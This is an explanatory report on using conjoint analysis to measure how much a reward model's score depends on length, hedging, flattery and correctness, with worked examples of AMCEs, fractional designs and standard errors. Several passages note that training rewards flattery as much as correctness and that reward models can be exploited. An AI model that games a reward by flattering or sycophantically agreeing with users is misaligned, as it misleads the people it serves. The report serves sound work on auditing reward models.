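# Using conjoint analysis to find out what reward models reward

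## Reward models, conjoint analysis and why they fit together

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score for how good the response is. Developers of AI assistants use it in place of human graders, who couldn't keep up with the amount of text a language model writes during training. Conjoint analysis is a much older technique from psychology and market research that estimates how much each feature of a product contributes to people's choices. Researchers vary the features and ask people to choose between the resulting products.

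A reward model's score, like a sales figure, shows which option came out ahead but not why. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on training language models from human feedback, lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste among the things that go into the score, along with the annotators' culture and the interface they worked in. Conjoint analysis is useful here because it is designed to separate such totals into the contributions of their parts.

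### From comparisons to a score

Training a reward model starts with comparisons. An annotator, usually a person and sometimes another AI system, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In *Lecture 2* of the same course, Lambert gives the example of a prompt asking for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other attributes the colour to light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". The annotator picks the first, and the pair goes into a dataset with many thousands of others.

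The reward model itself is normally a language model with a new last stage. *RRC* (2026), a paper on building rewards for training, describes the usual arrangement: the network reads prompt and response together, and a linear projection turns its final internal state into a single number. To fit that number to the annotators' choices, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

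P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the model scores response A at 2.0 and response B at 1.0. The gap is 1, and sigmoid(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that an annotator would pick A about 73 times in 100. A gap of 2 would give 88 in 100, and a gap of 0 would give 50. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B.

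The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both changes no prediction, so the comparisons cannot determine where the scale begins, and it may begin at a different point for each prompt. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) works through a small example of direct preference optimisation, a closely related method, and finds that the preferences recover the differences in reward within each situation but not the level. A response that scores 3 on a cookery question is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 1 on a legal question. A study of what a reward model rewards should compare responses to the same prompt.

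### What the score does in training

The simplest use of a reward model is to score several responses to a prompt and keep the best. In one of Lambert's tables, four responses to a prompt score 0.9, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, so the developer keeps the first. The developer also keeps the highest-scoring response to every other prompt, then trains the language model to imitate the responses kept. Lambert calls this rejection sampling.

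Reinforcement learning applies the score more forcefully. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, while a penalty holds the model near its starting point. Rawat gives the policy (the assignment of probabilities to responses) that strikes the best balance between the two:

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e^(score / λ),

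where λ is the weight of the penalty. Take two responses that were equally likely at the start and differ by half a point in score. With λ at 0.5, the better-scoring one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. With λ at 0.1, it becomes 148 times as likely. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the formula shows why small score differences matter, and it contains the total score and nothing else. Half a point that a response earned by flattering the user has the same effect as half a point that it earned by being right.

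An LLM judge does a similar job, but it is a general language model that a developer instructs to grade one response or compare two. It typically writes a short explanation and then gives a verdict. It needs no preference data of its own. *Preference model* is a common name for both reward models and LLM judges. *RightDiff* (2026) distinguishes a third family, generative reward models, which developers train specifically for judging but which also write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

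Sources disagree on which kind is best. Lambert reports that generative models tend to score lower than trained reward models on the standard tests, though they are cheaper to set up. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that generative models perform better on unfamiliar data. Some developers use several kinds at once. The technical report *GLM-5* (2026) describes a training system that mixes fixed rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models, and describes the generative ones as harder to exploit but noisier.

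### Conjoint analysis

Suppose a railway wants to know what its passengers value in a ticket. Its fast trains cost more, and the expensive tickets include a reserved seat. When a passenger buys one, the railway can't tell from its sales records whether they wanted the speed or the seat. Statisticians call it confounding when the effects of attributes that vary together are mixed in this way.

So the railway invents tickets, each described by three *attributes*. Each attribute has two possible values, or *levels*: the fare is £20 or £40, the journey takes two hours or three, and the seat is reserved or not. A combination of levels is a *profile*, and there are eight. A survey shows each passenger a series of pairs of tickets, with the levels drawn at random, and asks which of the two the passenger would buy. Because the draw is random, two-hour tickets in the survey cost no more on average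 than three-hour ones, so if passengers choose them more often, the journey time is the reason.

From the choices, the analyst works out how much passengers value each level, called its part-worth, without asking them directly. In the basic model, which *ConjointNet* (2025) sets out, the utility of a profile is the sum of the part-worths of its levels. Suppose the analysis finds that the £20 fare is worth 1.2 more than the £40 fare, two hours 0.8 more than three, and a reserved seat 0.4 more than none. A slow, cheap ticket without a reserved seat then has a utility of 1.2. A fast, expensive ticket with a reserved seat has the same utility (0.8 + 0.4), so passengers should split evenly between the two. Adding a reserved seat to the cheap ticket raises its utility to 1.6, and by the sigmoid formula about 60 per cent of passengers should then choose it.

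Real designs are larger. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014), asked Americans to choose between imaginary presidential candidates with eight attributes, six with six levels each and two with two. That makes 186,624 possible candidates, and each respondent saw six pairs. Researchers can estimate each level's contribution without having every profile judged, as long as each level appears often enough and in varied enough combinations with the others.

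The theory began in mathematical psychology. In 1964 R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey proved that if a person's ranking of combinations meets certain consistency conditions, each attribute can be given a numerical scale, even an attribute like comfort that no instrument measures. One condition is that anyone who prefers the two-hour train when both tickets cost £20 must also prefer it when both cost £40. Paul Green and Vithala Rao took the idea into marketing in 1971, and Green and V. Srinivasan turned it into a standard method, as *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026) recounts. Respondents at first rated whole profiles, but later studies asked them to choose between profiles. According to *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026), choices resemble real buying more closely and fit the economists' theory of random utility, which Daniel McFadden had developed into a working statistical model of choice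 in the 1970s. Hainmueller and his co-authors then restated the method in terms of causal inference and showed that randomly assigning levels lets a researcher estimate each attribute's average effect on choices without assuming anything about how respondents decide.

### The reward model as a respondent

McFadden's choice model and the Bradley-Terry formula are the same when there are two options. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) sets out the argument. A person's liking for an option has a steady part, V, and a random part that changes from one occasion to the next. The person picks A when V(A) plus its random part exceeds V(B) plus its own, so the choice depends on V(A) − V(B) and the difference between the random parts. If the random parts follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, their difference follows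 the logistic distribution, and the probability of choosing A is sigmoid(V(A) − V(B)). With r in place of V, this is the formula used to train reward models. Rawat explicitly describes Bradley-Terry reward learning as a binary logit model, which is the economists' name for this two-option case.

Reward modeling and conjoint analysis both draw on a choice rule that Luce published in 1959. When Paul Christiano and colleagues introduced the modern form of learning from human comparisons in 2017, they justified their formula as a special case of that rule, according to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024). Market researchers had already been using the rule for years. *Examining users preferences towards vertical graphical toolbars* (2012), an ordinary conjoint study of software design, lists the Bradley-Terry-Luce rule among the popular ways of turning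 estimated utilities into predicted choices.

A reward model is a utility function already fitted to choice data. Anyone with access to the model can compute its value for any text, but nobody can read off how that value depends on length or correctness, because the function is a neural network with many parameters and no single parameter represents either attribute. A researcher can use conjoint analysis to estimate these part-worths by treating the reward model as a respondent and having it score profiles.

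A reward model has some advantages over a passenger as a respondent. It does not tire after six pairs, and it gives the same score to the same text every time, because the random part of the formula described the annotators' choices, not the finished model. It also outputs utility directly, whereas a survey has to infer it from choices. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) notes that conjoint methods extend to ratings of this kind. Lambert points out that human preferences drift, depend on framing and can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Scores on a single scale rule out circular preferences, but an LLM judge that compares responses two at a time can still produce them.

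Some choice modellers have long objected to rating-based conjoint studies, arguing that no theory explains what a point on a rating scale means. In a reward model, a one-point gap is at least intended to mean odds of 2.7 to 1 that an annotator would prefer the higher-scoring response. How closely this holds depends on how well the model fits. Rawat stresses that pooling comparisons from many people produces a summary that depends on who did the labelling and how their disagreements were averaged, not a neutral "human preference". A reward model's part-worths describe that summary and may not match the preferences of any individual annotator.

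### Four attributes, and one pair of answers

This report refers to four attributes of a response throughout. Each could plausibly affect the reward model's score, though for two of them it is debatable whether they would raise or lower it.

*Length* is the number of words or tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Longer answers often contain more of what the user wanted, so annotators sometimes have good reason to prefer them. A model trained on their choices may then learn to favor length itself. Because of this concern, the widely copied judging prompt from the MT-Bench evaluation includes an instruction that the LLM judge should not let length influence it.

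*Hedging* is wording that expresses uncertainty about an answer, such as "I think" or "it may be". An annotator who cannot check a fact may mistake confidence for competence and mark the hedged answer down, while one who values honesty may mark it up, particularly where the answer is doubtful.

*Flattery* is praise or validation of the user, such as "What a thoughtful question!" People tend to enjoy praise, and annotators who wrote the prompt themselves are the ones being praised. Others will find it grating.

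*Correctness* is the attribute that is supposed to count. Lambert notes that OpenAI's instructions to annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, include pages of guidance on ranking answers by how helpful, truthful and harmless they are. But annotators can only penalise the errors they notice. Correctness also differs in kind from the other three attributes, because it depends on whether the text matches the world. A reader can count words or spot a compliment without knowing anything about the subject.

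Flattery is different from *sycophancy*, which here means agreeing with the user's stated view whether or not it is right. If a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, "Yes, it's Sydney" is sycophantic but contains no flattery, while "Good thinking, but it's Canberra" flatters the user without agreeing. An assistant can flatter in reply to any prompt, but it can be sycophantic only when the user has expressed an opinion. Sycophancy is also tied to correctness in a way that flattery is not, because agreeing with the user is correct only when the user is right. Many authors use "sycophancy" for both, so a result published under that name may concern either.

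Suppose a prompt asks who wrote *Frankenstein*. Answer A reads, "What a great question! Mary Shelley wrote it. The novel first came out in London in 1818, with no author's name on the title page." Answer B reads, "I'm not certain, but it may have been Percy Shelley." A reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. A is longer, unhedged, flattering and correct, and B is none of these. If the score is a sum of part-worths, the part-worths of these four attributes must add up to 1.5, but the comparison doesn't show how the 1.5 is divided among them. Each row below gives a division that fits the scores exactly.

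| Possible explanation | Longer | Unhedged | Flattering | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only correctness counts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Only style counts | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Mostly correctness, and flattery costs points | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

A developer would be content with the first row and alarmed by the second. A thousand more pairs of the same kind would not help to choose between them, because the four attributes would still vary together in every pair. Hainmueller and colleagues find the same problem in ordinary survey experiments. They cite a study that changed an immigrant's face, name and country of origin at the same time in a news story, and so could not show which of the three had influenced readers.

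It helps to score an answer that breaks the pattern. If replacing "Mary" with "Percy" in answer A, and changing nothing else, lowers the score from 2.0 to 1.9, then correctness was worth only 0.1 in this setting, and the first and third rows are both wrong. Four attributes with two levels each make sixteen profiles. A researcher who scored all sixteen could estimate every part-worth and check whether the part-worths add up to each profile's score.

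Flattery is harder to isolate, because changing one attribute of a text usually changes others. Cutting "What a great question!" from answer A removes the compliment, but it also makes the answer four words shorter. The railway could change the fare on an imaginary ticket without changing the journey time.

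## What a conjoint design would measure on a reward model

Part-worths are easy to interpret when they add up. If a reserved seat is worth 0.4 on every train, one number describes its value. But a reward model might deduct a lot for hedging in a correct answer and hardly anything in a wrong one, so the value of hedging would depend on which answers the researcher considers. Conjoint analysts handle this by estimating an average and stating what they averaged over.

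### The average effect of an attribute

Take an invented reward model that scores answers to factual questions by this formula:

r = 3.0 correct + 0.6 long + 0.4 flattering − 0.2 hedged − 1.2 (hedged and correct).

Each attribute counts as 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent. The last term, which applies only to answers that are both hedged and correct, is an interaction effect. Because of it, a hedge costs 0.2 points in a wrong answer and 1.4 points in a correct one. The sixteen profiles have these scores:

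| | Wrong, unhedged | Wrong, hedged | Correct, unhedged | Correct, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, no flattery | 0.0 | −0.2 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Short, flattering | 0.4 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Long, no flattery | 0.6 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Long, flattering | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 2.6 |

Hainmueller and colleagues proposed the average marginal component effect, or AMCE, as a summary of effects that vary in this way. For hedging on a reward model it is

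AMCE(hedged) = Σ p(c, l, f) × E[r(hedged, c, l, f) − r(unhedged, c, l, f)].

Here c, l and f are the levels of correctness, length and flattery. The sum runs over their eight combinations, p is the weight of each, and E is the average over prompts. For each combination, the researcher hedges an answer and records the change in score. The researcher then takes the weighted average of these changes.

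In the table, hedging lowers the score by 0.2 in each of the four wrong answers and by 1.4 in each of the four correct ones. For the same reward model, hedging's AMCE is therefore −0.8 if half the answers are correct, 0.1 × (−0.2) + 0.9 × (−1.4) = −1.28 if 90 per cent are, and −0.44 if 20 per cent are. The AMCE of correctness also changes, from 3.0 if no answers are hedged to 2.4 if half are. Length and flattery don't interact with any other attribute, so their AMCEs stay at 0.6 and 0.4 whatever the mix of answers.

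A researcher can report the interaction effect next to the average. Hainmueller and colleagues define the interaction effect as the difference between an attribute's effects at two levels of another attribute. For hedging and correctness, it is −1.4 − (−0.2) = −1.2.

A researcher can measure how changing one attribute of an answer affects a reward model's score by scoring both versions and subtracting. This can't be done directly with human respondents, because a voter who chooses between two candidates leaves no record of the choice they would have made if one of the candidates had been richer. Conjoint studies of people instead assign attributes at random and compare averages across many voters and profiles.

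### Three assumptions

To estimate the AMCE from recorded judgements, Hainmueller and colleagues first assume that earlier tasks do not affect later ones. People may violate this assumption by comparing new candidates with those they have already seen. A reward model can't, because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes, it scores each prompt and response in a single forward pass (one run through the network) and carries nothing over to the next. The same is true of an LLM judge if the researcher starts a new conversation for every comparison. If the judge makes fifty comparisons in one conversation, its input for the last one includes the other forty-nine.

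The order of the profiles within a task must not matter either. This also holds automatically for a reward model, because it scores one response at a time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists as a limitation of Bradley-Terry rewards that a response gets the same reward whatever the alternatives were. This limitation is useful in a conjoint study because the attributes of a competing response cannot alter the score.

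The assumption can fail for a pairwise judge, which receives both responses in one input. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, a conjoint study of a different task, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) had twelve language models recommend one of five hotels, with each hotel's price, guest rating and other attributes drawn at random. A top rating raised a hotel's chance of recommendation by 31.6 percentage points, and a high price lowered it by 30.0. First place in the list, which carries no information about the hotel, was worth about $12 a night on average, and in one model the advantage was about ten times larger. They randomised position separately, so it did not distort their other estimates. A researcher testing a pairwise judge can do the same, or can run each pair in both orders. The results then describe the judge's average over the two orders, but a particular verdict may still depend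 on which response came first.

The third assumption is randomisation, which requires that the levels a profile receives are unrelated to how the respondent would judge it, and that every combination in the average has some chance of appearing. No property of a reward model guarantees this. The assumption fails if the researcher collects existing long and short answers, because the long ones will also differ in other ways. It holds if the researcher sets the levels, either by drawing them at random or by writing all sixteen versions of each answer, provided that the rewriting changes nothing else. This is difficult with text.

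Some combinations of attributes make no sense. In their study of attitudes to immigrants, Hainmueller and colleagues left out profiles of doctors and research scientists without at least two years of college. Similarly, an AMCE for sycophancy can only cover prompts in which the user has expressed an opinion.

### From scores to choices

The Bradley-Terry formula turns these scores into predicted choices. A correct answer with a hedge scores 1.4 below the same answer without one. Since sigmoid(−1.4) is 0.20, an annotator should pick the hedged version about 20 per cent of the time. If the answer is wrong, the gap is 0.2, and the annotator should pick the hedged version about 45 per cent of the time.

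These percentages are not AMCEs, although *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers sometimes confuse the two. An AMCE for choices compares how often a hedged answer and its unhedged version each beat a randomly drawn opponent, rather than how often one beats the other. The opponent may itself be hedged, wrong or flattering. If all sixteen profiles are equally likely, a correct answer beats a random opponent 79.8 per cent of the time without a hedge and 59.4 per cent with one. For a wrong answer, the figures are 32.0 and 28.7 per cent. Hedging therefore lowers the chance of winning by about 20 points when the answer is correct and 3 when it is wrong, giving an AMCE of about −12 points.

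Bansak and colleagues also warn against inferring a majority preference from the sign of an AMCE, because the average mixes the direction of preferences with their strength. Suppose flattery raised the score by 0.1 on ninety prompts out of a hundred and lowered it by 2.0 on the other ten. The AMCE would be −0.11, even though flattery raised the score on most prompts. Bansak and colleagues find that a human study can hardly estimate the share of voters who prefer an attribute, because each voter makes too few choices. With a reward model, the researcher can score both versions of the answer for every prompt and count the prompts on which the attribute raises the score.

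Choice probabilities also create interactions that are absent from the scores. In the example, flattery always adds 0.4 to an answer's score. When two answers are otherwise tied, that raises the flattering answer's chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent, but an answer that is already 3 points ahead gains only 1.5 percentage points, from 95.3 to 96.8. A study that records only choices could therefore find that flattery matters less for correct answers, even though the reward model adds the same amount to correct and incorrect answers alike.

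### Uniform and population AMCEs

An AMCE depends on weights that someone has to choose. Hainmueller and colleagues suggested equal weights unless there was a strong reason to use others. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, call the equally weighted version the uniform AMCE and contrast it with the population AMCE, which weights each profile by how often it occurs in the researcher's chosen target population. Of the conjoint studies they reviewed in political science journals from 2014 to 2018, 88 per cent drew every attribute from a uniform distribution.

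De la Cuesta and colleagues use an earlier experiment on candidates' gender to show that the choice of profile distribution can change a conclusion. In the original analysis, being a woman lowered a congressional candidate's chance of being chosen by 0.09 percentage points, which is practically nothing. But the uniform design had made two-thirds of the imaginary Republicans neutral or pro-choice on abortion, while among 296 real Republican legislators, one was pro-choice and two were neutral. When the researchers weighted the profiles to match the real Congress, being a woman hurt Republican candidates and helped Democratic ones.

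The two kinds of AMCE differ only if the attribute interacts with others and the target population is not uniform. In the example, the difference for hedging is the interaction effect times the difference in the share of correct answers. Moving from 50 to 90 per cent correct changes the AMCE by −1.2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = −0.48, from −0.8 to −1.28. The table also shows the corresponding effects on choices, with opponents drawn from the same population.

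| Share of answers that are correct | AMCE of hedging on the score | AMCE of hedging on the chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.44 | −6 points |
| 50% (uniform) | −0.80 | −12 points |
| 90% | −1.28 | −25 points |

A researcher can design the experiment around the target population from the start. De la Cuesta and colleagues describe one design that draws whole profiles at their real frequencies, and another that draws each attribute separately at its real frequency. The second design needs less data about the population, but it gives the right answer only if no three attributes interact. In a third design, the attribute under study has a uniform distribution, while the others follow their distribution in the target population.

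The researcher can also reweight afterwards. If they have scored all sixteen versions of every answer, this loses no precision, because the effect in each combination is already known. Otherwise the estimate becomes less precise. Suppose the researcher drew 1,000 profiles uniformly and needs an estimate for a population in which 90 per cent of answers are correct. Each correct profile gets a weight of 1.8 and each wrong one a weight of 0.2. By the formula that de la Cuesta and colleagues use for effective sample size, the 1,000 weighted profiles give about as much precision as 610 equally weighted ones.

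The right population might be the answers an assistant writes today or the answers it will write after training against the reward model, and these can differ. A narrower question can need a different average. A developer who wants to know how the score would change if the assistant dropped its current hedges should average over the answers that are now hedged. If only 20 per cent of those are correct, the average gain is 0.44, even if 90 per cent of the assistant's answers overall are correct.

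### What a half-size design loses

The texts take much more work to write than to score. Sixteen versions of an answer to each of 500 prompts make 8,000 texts, and ten attributes would require 1,024 versions per prompt. Experimenters in other fields often reduce the work with a fractional factorial design, which uses a carefully chosen subset of the versions.

Pashley and Bind (2019), in *Causal Inference for Multiple Non-Randomized Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs*, set out the usual recipe. The researcher codes each attribute as +1 when it is present and −1 when it is absent, writes out every combination of all but the last attribute, and sets the last by multiplying others together. In the example, flattery could be the product of correctness, length and hedging. A short, wrong, unhedged answer gets (−1) × (−1) × (−1) = −1, so it contains no flattery. Eight of the sixteen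 profiles remain:

| | Wrong, unhedged | Wrong, hedged | Correct, unhedged | Correct, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, no flattery | 0.0 | | | 1.6 |
| Short, flattering | | 0.2 | 3.4 | |
| Long, no flattery | | 0.4 | 3.6 | |
| Long, flattering | 1.0 | | | 2.6 |

The uniform AMCE of hedging is still correct. The four hedged answers average 1.2 and the four unhedged ones 2.0, a difference of −0.8. The interaction between hedging and correctness also seems right. Hedging lowers the reward by 1.4 among the correct answers and by 0.2 among the wrong ones, so the interaction is −1.2.

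However, the same eight scores also imply an interaction between length and flattery. Among the short answers, the flattering ones average 1.0 more than the others, and among the long answers they average 0.2 less. The difference is again −1.2, although the formula behind the scores contains no such interaction. Because flattery is the product of the other three attributes, length times flattery always has the same sign as hedging times correctness, so the two calculations add and subtract the same eight scores in the same way. Statisticians call two effects aliases when a design cannot distinguish them.

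A second invented reward model makes the consequences clearer:

r = 2.4 correct + 1.2 long + 1.0 flattering − 0.8 hedged − 1.2 (long and flattering).

This formula gives exactly the scores in the half-size table, but it differs from the first formula by 0.6 on each of the eight missing profiles. Under the second formula, hedging lowers the score by 0.8 whether the answer is right or wrong, so the AMCE of hedging is −0.8 in any population. A developer whose assistant is correct 90 per cent of the time would need to know whether the AMCE is −0.8 or −1.28, and could not find out from the half-size design.

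*Effect Aliasing in Observational Studies* (2024) describes the general pattern for designs of this type, called resolution IV. The main effects (the average effects of single attributes) are not aliased with interactions between pairs of attributes, but those interactions can be aliased with one another. The main effects are aliased with interactions among three attributes. In the example, flattery is aliased with the interaction between correctness, length and hedging. The design suits experimenters who can assume that such higher-order interactions are negligible, and that assumption needs testing for a neural network.

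Scoring one of the missing profiles would distinguish between these two formulas. A short, correct, unhedged answer without flattery scores 3.0 under the first and 2.4 under the second. A more general remedy is to draw the eight versions for each prompt at random from all sixteen. The number of texts stays the same, and over many prompts no two effects remain confounded. Hainmueller and colleagues preferred random draws to the small, systematically selected sets of profiles that the conjoint literature recommended at the time. Their randomisation assumption explains this preference, because the data alone cannot support any estimate that depends on a profile with no chance of appearing.

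### Regression on scores, logit on choices

The simplest analysis is a linear regression of the score on four 0/1 variables, one for each attribute, with a separate constant for each prompt. With all sixteen profiles from the first formula, the coefficients are 2.4 for correctness, 0.6 for length, 0.4 for flattery and −0.8 for hedging. These are the uniform AMCEs. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* proves that independent randomisation of the attributes is enough for this result, even when preferences are not additive.

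Adding an interaction term makes the coefficients easy to misread. With 0/1 coding, the coefficient on hedging becomes −0.2, which is the effect of hedging in wrong answers only. With −1/+1 coding, it is −0.4, half the AMCE, because adding a hedge to an answer changes the variable by two units. Pashley and Bind note the same factor of two.

The alternative is a logit, the standard tool in choice modelling. The researcher records which of two responses scored higher and fits the Bradley-Terry formula to these wins and losses. This is necessary when the respondent only picks a winner, as a pairwise judge does. For a reward model, it discards the size of the score difference and raises a puzzle about the error term.

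In McFadden's model, the error term covers everything that affects a person's choice but that the researcher hasn't observed, including individual tastes and attributes missing from the survey. With a single reward model, there are no differences in taste between respondents, and the hedged version of a correct answer loses to the unhedged version every time. The 20 per cent in the example is a prediction about annotators. If the four attributes completely determined the score, and the logit included the right interaction, larger coefficients would always fit the wins and losses better, so there would be no best estimate. In practice this doesn't happen, because the score also depends on features of the text that the researcher has left out, such as word choice or formatting, and these supply the error term.

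The size of a logit coefficient depends on how much the omitted features matter. If their contribution to the gap between two scores follows a logistic distribution with scale s, the logit estimates each part-worth divided by s. For example, two reward models might both deduct 1.4 for a hedge in a correct answer. In the first, omitted features matter little and s is 0.5, so the logit coefficient is −2.8. In the second, they matter more and s is 2, so the coefficient is −0.7. The first coefficient is four times as large even though both models deduct the same amount for hedging.

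To compare models, Baig and colleagues rely on AMCEs in percentage points and treat their logit as a secondary analysis. Percentage points have the same meaning for every model, though strong omitted features still shrink them towards zero. Ratios are another option, because s cancels out. The $12 a night for first place in the hotel list is one such ratio. In the running example, the uniform AMCE of hedging is a third the size of the AMCE of correctness (0.8 against 2.4), and would still be if the developer doubled every score.

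Raw scores avoid the logit's error term, but their scale also depends on noise in the choices used for training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the training of a reward model as logistic regression on reward differences. The error term in that regression is the annotators' inconsistency, so a model trained on consistent annotators' labels will tend to have wider gaps than one trained on erratic labels, even if both groups value the same things. Training also determines wide gaps less precisely than narrow ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* notes that the training update from a pair is proportional to one minus the probability the model already assigns to the annotator's choice. At a gap of 3 in favor of that choice, this factor is about 0.05, a tenth of its value at a gap of zero.

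The starting point of the scale is a separate problem, because it is arbitrary and may differ from one prompt to the next. Suppose a researcher scored long answers to a cookery question and short answers to a legal one, and the scale for the cookery question started 5 points higher. Length would then appear to be worth 5.6 points instead of 0.6. This doesn't affect the AMCE, because it compares versions of an answer to the same prompt. The separate constant for each prompt in the regression has the same purpose.

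Developers could remove most of this ambiguity during training. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* argues that the theory allows annotators to compare responses to different prompts. Enough of these comparisons would put all the scores on a common scale with a single arbitrary zero point.

### Prompts as the sample

If 300 people each judge ten profiles, a survey researcher has 3,000 judgements but only 300 independent sources of information. Someone who cares about a candidate's profession in the first task will probably care about it in the tenth. Hainmueller and colleagues therefore advise researchers to cluster standard errors by respondent, which allows one person's judgements to be related in any way and treats only different people as independent. They also suggest the block bootstrap, which resamples whole respondents many times and measures how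 much the estimate varies.

A study of one reward model has only one respondent, and the model's scores contain no random error. The uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts. A researcher who tests 200 questions usually wants to know how the model scores answers to similar questions in general, and a different 200 would have given a somewhat different result. The researcher should therefore cluster standard errors by prompt, rather than by respondent as in a conjoint study of people.

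Suppose each of the 200 prompts has all sixteen versions of an answer, which makes 3,200 scores and eight hedged-unhedged pairs per prompt. The researcher averages the eight differences within each prompt and then averages the 200 results. If the prompt averages have a standard deviation of 1.0, the standard error is 1.0 / √200, or about 0.07, and a 95 per cent interval around −0.8 runs from −0.94 to −0.66. Treating all 1,600 pairs as independent would give a standard error of about 0.03 and an interval less than half as wide. Adding prompts would improve the estimate more than adding versions of the same 200 answers, which would help little.

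Prompts may come in groups. Fifty questions built on the template "What is the capital of ...?" are so similar that it would be safer to treat them as one cluster. The same reasoning limits claims about reward models as a class. The sample for those claims is the set of models tested, so a study that runs 10,000 prompts on one model has a sample size of one.

Writing the versions takes effort, so a researcher may want to stop as soon as the estimates are precise enough. But repeatedly checking an ordinary confidence interval and stopping when it looks good makes false findings more likely. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* provides intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks them. In its tests on common conjoint settings, these intervals often reduced the average sample size by more than a quarter. The method treats respondents as the independent units,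 so for a reward model the researcher would add one prompt at a time, with all its versions.

### Errors in human choices

People do not always give the same answer to the same question, which matters when comparing a reward model with the annotators it is supposed to imitate. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) reran eight published political conjoint studies and repeated each respondent's first task a few moments later, with the left and right profiles swapped. On average, respondents picked the same profile 77 per cent of the time. Across all the surveys, none of the 9,472 respondents reported noticing the repeated question.

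Clayton and colleagues model response error as a probability τ that a recorded choice is the opposite of the respondent's real preference. Two answers to the same question agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 1 − 2τ(1 − τ). An agreement rate of 77 per cent therefore corresponds to a τ of about 0.13. In a choice between two options, these errors multiply the AMCE by 1 − 2τ, here 0.73, so a real effect of −20 percentage points shows up as about −15. Dividing the estimate by the same factor corrects it if errors are equally common for all preferences.

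For a reward model, τ is zero. Even if the model had learned the annotators' real preferences perfectly, its effects on choices would look about a third larger than the annotators' uncorrected estimates, and someone comparing the two carelessly would conclude that the model exaggerates. A judge that samples its verdicts at random can contradict itself, and researchers can estimate its τ in the same way, by repeating tasks. They should swap the order of the responses when they repeat a task, as Clayton and colleagues did, because otherwise a judge that always picks the first response would agree with itself perfectly.

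Errors in the labels can also distort what the reward model learns. Suppose annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with the part-worths of the running example, but 15 per cent of them are recorded the wrong way round. A response that is better by 3.0 points, the part-worth of correctness, should win 95 per cent of the time. In the labels it wins only 82 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1.5. A gap of 0.6, the part-worth of length, shrinks only to 0.41. The trained model therefore values correctness less than four times as much as length, although the annotators valued it five times as much. Because no response can be expected to win more than 85 per cent of its comparisons in the labels, however large the real gap, gaps above about 1.7 never fit them.

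### Effects that run through another attribute

An attribute may matter because of what readers infer from it. Longer answers, for instance, may win because they seem more thorough. Perceived thoroughness is then called a mediator, and the part of the effect that runs through it is called the indirect effect. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in elections. American voters who learn only that a candidate is Black tend to infer that the candidate is a Democrat, so an apparent effect of race may be an effect of party.

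Listing the candidate's party changes what the experiment measures. If party isn't listed, the AMCE of race is a total effect, which includes everything voters infer from race. Listing party and randomising it removes the part of that effect that worked through beliefs about party. Both estimates are valid, but they measure different effects, so studies that list different attributes may disagree for this reason alone.

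The same applies to length. Suppose a researcher who varies only length finds an AMCE of 0.6, and that it falls to 0.2 when the researcher also varies thoroughness independently, for example by fixing the number of separate points each answer covers. Aklin and colleagues explain that the 0.4 difference combines the indirect effect of length through thoroughness with any interaction between the two attributes. To separate them, the researcher has to know how much length changes perceived thoroughness. Aklin and colleagues propose showing a separate group of respondents the profiles without the mediator, in this case thoroughness, and asking them to guess it.

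Even then, the method needs assumptions that randomisation can't guarantee. People who infer the mediator must not differ systematically in their preferences from those who don't, after adjusting for known characteristics. Stating the mediator must also have the same effect as leaving people to infer it. In an experiment on mayoral candidates, Aklin and colleagues found that much of the effect of race was mediated by party, in opposite directions for Democratic and Republican respondents. Political experience had a large direct effect and only a small indirect one.

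These methods are easier to apply to annotators than to reward models, because annotators can report how thorough an answer seems to them, while a reward model returns only a score. A researcher can ask people or an LLM judge to rate thoroughness instead, but those ratings describe how the raters see the text and may not match anything the reward model computes.

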